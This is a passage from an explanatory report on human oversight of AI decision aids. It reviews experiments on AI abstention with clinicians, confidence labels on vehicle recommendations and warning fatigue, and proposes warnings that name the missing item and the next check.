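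Abstention had a less welcome effect on doctors and nurses. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 hospital clinicians written cases of patients struggling to breathe. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, or none of them. The clinicians decided on a treatment for each condition. They judged three cases without AI and then six with it.

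For 125 clinicians, the AI always showed a score for all three conditions. For the other 134, it withheld its wrong predictions, along with a few right ones, and displayed "the model defers to you" in their place. These clinicians first had to tick a box confirming that a deferral was not an opinion about the patient. The table covers only the conditions for which the software judged the prediction potentially harmful:

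| | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments not given | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Prediction shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Prediction withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions brought unneeded treatment back to its usual level, but clinicians still failed to give 42% of needed treatments, significantly more than without AI. Some may have taken a missing score to mean the patient didn't have the condition, despite the box they had ticked. Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that the conditions with a score came to mind more easily. That would fit the fault-tree experiments, in which people gave too little weight to whatever the diagram left out.

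The clinicians became worse at telling who needed treatment, not just more cautious about treating. A rough d′, which measures this ability, is 0.75 without AI, 0.43 with predictions withheld and 0.10 with mostly wrong predictions on display, calculated from the averages in the table. By this measure, abstention avoided about half the damage, but clinicians still did worse than on their own. However, the difference in overall accuracy between 55% and 62% was not statistically significant, and the cases without AI always came first, so tiredness may have contributed.

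The increase in missed treatments was 13 points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool and 2 points among those who had. Practice with such tools may help, but the experienced group was also older and included more physicians. The researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold, so the software withheld every wrong one. A real system would have a harder task because it would not know the diagnoses.

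The wildlife and hospital results can both be right. In the wildlife study, people answered a single question about each photograph, and when the prediction was hidden they had no other model output to rely on. In the hospital study, clinicians saw some scores but not others, so they could easily read a missing score as a "no".

### Confidence levels that change reliance but not discrimination

In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 students chose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on each of 200 missions. A program recommended one and was right 75% of the time. For 67 students, it also labeled its recommendations "highly" or "somewhat" confident. They had learned that these labels meant 90% and 60%.

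The students clearly used the labels. When the program was only somewhat confident, they took longer and followed its advice less. They rejected more of its wrong advice but also more of its right advice, so their d′, which measures how well they told the two apart, did not change significantly. Overall, students with the labels were no better at this than students without them, and no faster.

A more detailed display did improve d′, by about a third of a standard deviation. It showed which factors the program had taken into account, such as rain on a vehicle's route, and how each had affected its calculation. If the program had overlooked the rain, the rain symbol was missing from its graph. The students improved by accepting more of the right advice, but they did not reject more of the wrong advice. A missing symbol is easy to overlook, and an explicit line such as "rain on route: not included"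 might have worked better, but the experiment didn't include one.

Language models often express confidence in words. A phrase like "I'm not certain" can help an overseer only if answers that contain it are wrong more often than answers that don't. Developers can check this by comparing error rates in past answers. If 30% of answers with the phrase were wrong, compared with 10% of those without it, the phrase is informative. If the share is 20% for both, the phrase can only make people more suspicious of answers that are as good as the rest. The interface also has to show the phrase with the answer. In Vohra's test, a form separated Claude's diagnosis from its admission that there was no image. Jabbour and colleagues cite evidence that people can learn through experience how far to trust an AI, so feedback on past answers may help overseers learn how much to rely on such phrases.

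### Why the results conflict

Part of the answer is how much the confidence label reveals. With two vehicles to choose from, advice that is right 60% of the time is still better than a coin toss. The label therefore doesn't change the best decision for a student with no other information, who should accept the program's advice whether it is highly or somewhat confident. If the two labels are equally common, that student will be right 75% of the time.

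*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* describes an earlier experiment with pilots that used a much more informative signal. Advice about ice on the aircraft was right 89% of the time when the system's confidence was high and only 25% of the time when it was low. If the two levels were equally common and there were only two options, a pilot who accepted all the advice would be right 57% of the time, and one who accepted high-confidence advice and did the opposite of the rest would be right 82%. Pilots who saw the confidence level followed wrong advice less often than pilots who knew only the system's overall reliability. Many reported always disagreeing with low-confidence advice, which meant they also rejected it when it was right.

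A weak signal can still help people who have evidence of their own. A student who would be right 70% of the time alone could accept only highly confident advice, decide the other missions alone, and be right in (90 + 70) / 2 = 80% of missions. A student who would be right only 55% of the time alone would do better to accept all the advice. The benefit also shrinks if people struggle with the same cases as the model. In the wildlife experiment, people who did not see the model's prediction correctly judged 66.3% of the photographs the model got right, but only 50.5% of those it got wrong.

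How much other work people have may matter too. Alarms with several levels of urgency have helped people who were doing a second task at the same time, perhaps because the levels showed them which alarms could wait. The students choosing vehicles had only one task and up to 25 seconds for each decision.

### Warning fatigue

Warning fatigue is a decline in people's response to warnings after they have seen many that didn't matter. It can be reasonable. At the rates in the earlier OOD detector example, an overseer gets 555 flags, of which 60 (about 11%) correctly mark unfamiliar cases. If each flag takes three minutes to check, the overseer spends nearly 28 hours on them, or about 28 minutes for each unfamiliar case found. Some of those cases will have sound outputs anyway. An overseer who already has a full day's work may sensibly decide to skip the flags, and will then miss the serious cases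 too.

A check is worth making if

p × H > C

Here p is the probability that the flag leads to a correction, H is the harm that the correction prevents, and C is the burden of the check in the same units. If 1 flag in 20 leads to a correction, H has to be more than 20 times C for the check to be worthwhile. Checking at that rate may be easy to justify for a missed brain haemorrhage but not for a mislabelled holiday photograph.

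The experiments in this section used far better signals than most overseers would get. Both warnings about apartments were correct, and 89% of the predictions withheld from clinicians were wrong. The sessions were also short, with the clinicians judging nine cases and the students finishing within two hours. So none of these results shows how people respond after months of working with a signal that is usually a false alarm.

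Designers can play down missing values that could not change the decision. They can also reduce needless warnings about unusual inputs, without changing the detector, by comparing past flags with outcomes and dropping the types of flag that seldom led to a correction. A warning that would appear on every scan should go to the people who maintain the system, since a doctor can do little with it.

Hospitals should also measure fatigue directly, by planting a few faults with correct warnings and comparing how many of these faults overseers catch in their first month and in their sixth. The number of dismissed warnings is a poor substitute, because it rises both when overseers stop reading the warnings and when they correctly recognise false alarms.

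### A bare warning and one that names the next check

A warning alone can lower reliance without helping people tell good outputs from bad. Suppose 100 cases carry the warning "Unusual case: use caution", and the AI is wrong in 30 of them. An overseer with no further evidence who rejects half the outputs at random will, on average, reject 15 of the 30 wrong ones and 35 of the 70 right ones. Overreliance falls by half, but only 50 decisions are correct, compared with 70 if the overseer had accepted everything.

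Now suppose the warning names a missing test whose result, in 90% of cases, correctly shows whether the output is right. An overseer who orders the test will reject 27 of the wrong outputs and accept 63 of the right ones, for 90 correct decisions. The new evidence improves the decisions, and the warning helps by prompting the overseer to get it.

None of these experiments compared a bare warning with a specific one for the same cases. The wildlife notice was bare and still helped a little, probably because people could take a closer look at the photograph. A closer look is less likely to help if the decisive fact isn't on the screen. The apartment message named the odd feature, and people could judge it against the rest of the listing. The clinicians' notice named the condition but gave neither a reason nor a next step.

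Specific versions of these signals might read as follows:

| Signal | Bare version | Version with the item and the next check |
|---|---|---|
| Missing input | "Some data are missing." | "Lactate: not received. A high result would change this rating. Call the laboratory or repeat the test." |
| Unusual input | "This scan is unusual." | "Patient is 4 years old. The model learned from adults only. Ask a children's radiologist to read the scan." |
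| Low confidence | "Somewhat confident." | "Bleeding or calcification: the model cannot separate them on this scan. Compare with the earlier scan." |
| Abstention | "The model defers to you." | "Heart failure: not assessed. This is not evidence against it. Examine the patient for signs of fluid." |

An OOD score is not enough to produce the specific version of the warning, because it is a single number with no reason attached. That version also needs the child's age, which comes from the patient's record, and the limit on the training data, which comes from the developers. If the software has only a high score, it should not guess at a reason. A wrong explanation could lead the overseer to check a patient's age when the scan is unusual because someone uploaded the wrong file.
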